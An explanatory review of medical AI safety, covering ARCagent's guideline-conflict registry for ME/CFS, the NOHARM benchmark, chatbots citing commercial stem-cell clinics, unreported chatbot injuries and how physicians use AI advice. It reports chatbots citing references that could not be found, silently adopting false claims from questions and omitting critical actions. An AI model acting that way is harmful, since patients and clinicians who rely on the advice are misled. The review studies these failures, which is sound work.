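Medical guidelines can disagree with each other or change. In ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome), exertion can make symptoms worse. NICE's 2007 guideline recommended graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity in fixed steps, but its 2021 guideline rejects the therapy, partly because of reports of harm. A system that retrieved the 2007 guideline could therefore recommend exercise that makes a patient more ill.

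Chen (2026), in *ARCagent*, describes a question-answering system built for such cases. It searches 1,706 passages from ten sources and uses a registry of four known disagreements. These concern exercise therapy, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a talking treatment), the diagnostic criteria and the name of the illness. For each one, the registry records which position each guideline takes. The system works as follows:

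1. The program compares the question with a list of trigger phrases for each disagreement, which includes everyday wording as well as clinical terms.
2. It ranks the passages by a score that combines keyword matches, bonuses for the subject and type of question, and an adjustment for conflicts. The adjustment adds 1 to passages marked as part of a disagreement if the question matched a trigger, and subtracts 2 if it did not. No source may supply more than two passages, so one long guideline can't crowd out the others.
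3. If the passages come from guidelines with opposing positions, the program adds a notice to the prompt, and the model has to present both positions and name their sources. If the guidelines agree, the notice tells the model that instead.

The advantage is that the language model doesn't have to detect the contradiction itself. Because the registry is a plain text file, a clinical specialist can also update it when a guideline changes, without retraining anything.

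However, the system can't report a disagreement that nobody has entered, and a question in unexpected words may not match any trigger. If a patient asks whether to "do a little more each day" and that phrase is not on the list, the program subtracts 2 from the scores of the marked passages, which include NICE's own advice on exercise. The bonuses for subject may make up for this, but the rule could lower the ranking of the warning the patient needs. The ten sources also leave out the 2007 NICE guideline, although Chen argues that a collection should include superseded versions so that it doesn't suppress any guideline's position.

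Chen tested ARCagent on 1,200 questions and used a small language model to check each answer for a list of key points. ARCagent scored 95.3%, compared with 91.1% for Grok-4.20, the model it is built on, without retrieval. On questions about the disagreements, ARCagent scored 92.5% and Grok 87.6%. A simpler version that retrieved passages without the full set of adjustments scored 89.3% overall, so ordinary retrieval made Grok slightly worse. But when three medical graduate students rated a sample of 50 questions and answers, Grok alone scored slightly higher than ARCagent, at 94.1% against 93.6%. The evidence that the registry improves answers therefore comes from the small model's scoring.

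When asked whether doctors still recommend graded exercise therapy, Grok without the registry replied that they do not and cited NICE's warning. (Chen's discussion wrongly describes this reply as treating the therapy as established.) ARCagent, which uses the registry, gave the same advice but added that IQWiG, a German institute that evaluates treatments, had found low-certainty evidence of a short-term benefit from structured activity in some patients. Elsewhere, Chen describes the institute's finding as a benefit from CBT, so the added claim about activity may be a mistake. A registry entry that misstates a guideline could put the same error into every answer on the subject.

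NICE's 2007 guideline is outdated, whereas NICE and the German institute currently disagree about the evidence. A doctor needs to know about this disagreement, but a patient who reads about it might decide to try the exercise. ARCagent has a separate mode for patients, with plainer and more cautious wording. The test did not examine what patients would do after reading ARCagent's answers.

### Potential harm in test answers

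*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured how much harm AI advice could do if a doctor followed it exactly. Its benchmark, NOHARM, is based on 100 questions that Stanford doctors sent to specialists about real patients, and includes ten variations of each case that shouldn't change the advice. Twenty-nine physicians rated how harmful it would be to take or omit each of 4,249 possible actions. The researchers then tested 20 general models and 4 clinical tools that use retrieval.

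Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could have caused severe harm. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Harmful recommendations were less common but could be serious. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication.

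The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. This is encouraging for retrieval, but it doesn't prove that retrieval was the reason. The companies behind these tools also write detailed instructions for them, and the researchers had no versions without retrieval to compare them with.

NOHARM gives omissions with worse consequences more weight, which a plain count of supported claims does not. Part of its score is a weighted recall:

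recall = weight of the necessary actions in the plan / weight of all necessary actions

An action has a weight of 1 if omitting it could cause mild harm, 8 if the harm could be moderate and 24 if it could be severe. Suppose a patient needs six actions, one with a weight of 24, one with a weight of 8 and four with a weight of 1. The total weight is 36. A plan that omits only the action weighted 24 includes five of the six, but its recall is 12/36, or 0.33. The researchers chose these weights because they gave stable rankings of the models. The weights don't mean that severe harm is exactly 24 times as bad as mild harm.

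An AI grader checked each plan against the list of actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but it often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Wu and colleagues state that the results are not rates of harm in real care.

Sources that profit from bad advice are another danger. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test led by Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences. His team put 540 queries to six chatbots about stem cells as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments and 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

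| Chatbot | Links to businesses selling treatments |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

About one in six of these commercial links led to clinics that offer a behavioural therapy for autism, not stem cells. The researchers believe the clinics wrote pages about stem cells just to appear in more searches. An answer could repeat a claim from such a page, cite it correctly and pass a check for faithfulness. The wide range between chatbots suggests that developers can do a lot about this by choosing sources differently. The team counted links, so the results don't show how many people bought an unproven treatment or were harmed by one.

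### Injuries that nobody counts

No one knows how many people have come to harm after following medical advice from an AI system. Reiter (2026) points out in *AI in Healthcare* that governments don't require anyone to report chatbot incidents, and that most people have never heard of the databases that collect them. Most of the trials of chatbot harm that Reiter has seen also used people pretending to be patients.

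Even the existing records can confuse potential harm with injury, so the number of entries in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents does not measure how many people were injured. An AI system writes the explanation for each classification in the monitor. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Dispense Inaccurate and Potentially Harmful Medical Advice* (2026) classifies a study of chatbot answers as an incident with "realized or ongoing" harm, on the grounds that many adults use chatbots for health questions. A month later, OECD's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Frequently Give Inaccurate Medical Advice* (2026) covered a similar study that found about one in four answers wrong, but this time the explanation was that the study reported no actual harm.

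The patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. In one of its examples, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard*, a chatbot wrongly approved an electrode placement that could have burned a patient if someone had followed the advice.

The lack of records doesn't show that the systems are safe. If NOHARM is right that most severe errors are omissions, many injuries would be hard to trace. A patient whose doctor never ordered a test may not learn that the test could have caught the disease earlier, and so would have no reason to blame the software.

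The best evidence about real patients comes from clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health, where clinicians used a language model that had summaries of the relevant guidelines. Lewis and colleagues report that, across more than 39,000 visits, clinicians with access to the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors. A later randomised trial of essentially the same system, reported by Bergamaschi and colleagues, also found better treatment plans but no statistically significant reduction in treatment failures within 14 days. Better treatment plans may thus have little measurable effect on patients, at least over two weeks.

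### The clinician as the last check

US law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Kim and colleagues note that regulators also emphasise this ability in their guidance, so that clinicians don't rely primarily on automated advice.

Citations may not be enough to meet this condition. Fewer than half of the cited passages in the expert evaluation were relevant. Among Llama's references, 34.5% did not come from the search, and when the researchers looked up a sample of these, they could not confirm the existence of 77.2%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 11.1% and 13.3%. Few doctors have time to open every link, and those who did would often find nothing that supported the advice.

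The answer may also not show what influenced it. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's test, answers that didn't mention the false assertion in the question had still adopted it in 61–88% of cases, depending on the model, while answers that didn't mention an invented clinical claim had adopted it in only 2–15%. A clinician who doesn't know what is in the context can't tell whether an answer that mentions no false claim has adopted one.

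In a randomised study of how well doctors use AI advice, Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians write plans for six NOHARM cases each. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. Their plans were better when they had access to AI, but still worse than those of many AI systems working alone.

One reason is that the physicians often left out good suggestions, although people usually worry that doctors will trust AI too much. If the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4. Physicians who used the chatbot sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average.

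Google got a similar result with a different procedure. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for a total of 200 cases, then could revise them after seeing an AI recommendation. The share of plans that followed BMJ Best Practice rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The revisions raised the ratings of 25.5% of the plans and lowered the ratings of 3.0%. The starting figure was low partly because more than half of the chosen cases involved hospital or specialist care.

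The AI advice in both studies was mostly good, so the results show how readily doctors accept good advice but provide little evidence of how often they catch dangerous advice. Reviewing the basis for a recommendation also doesn't help doctors catch the most common severe error, a missing recommendation. In Google's procedure, physicians had their own plan to compare with the AI's, which could help them notice an omission in either one. Bergamaschi and colleagues did not test whether this works better than showing physicians the AI's plan first.
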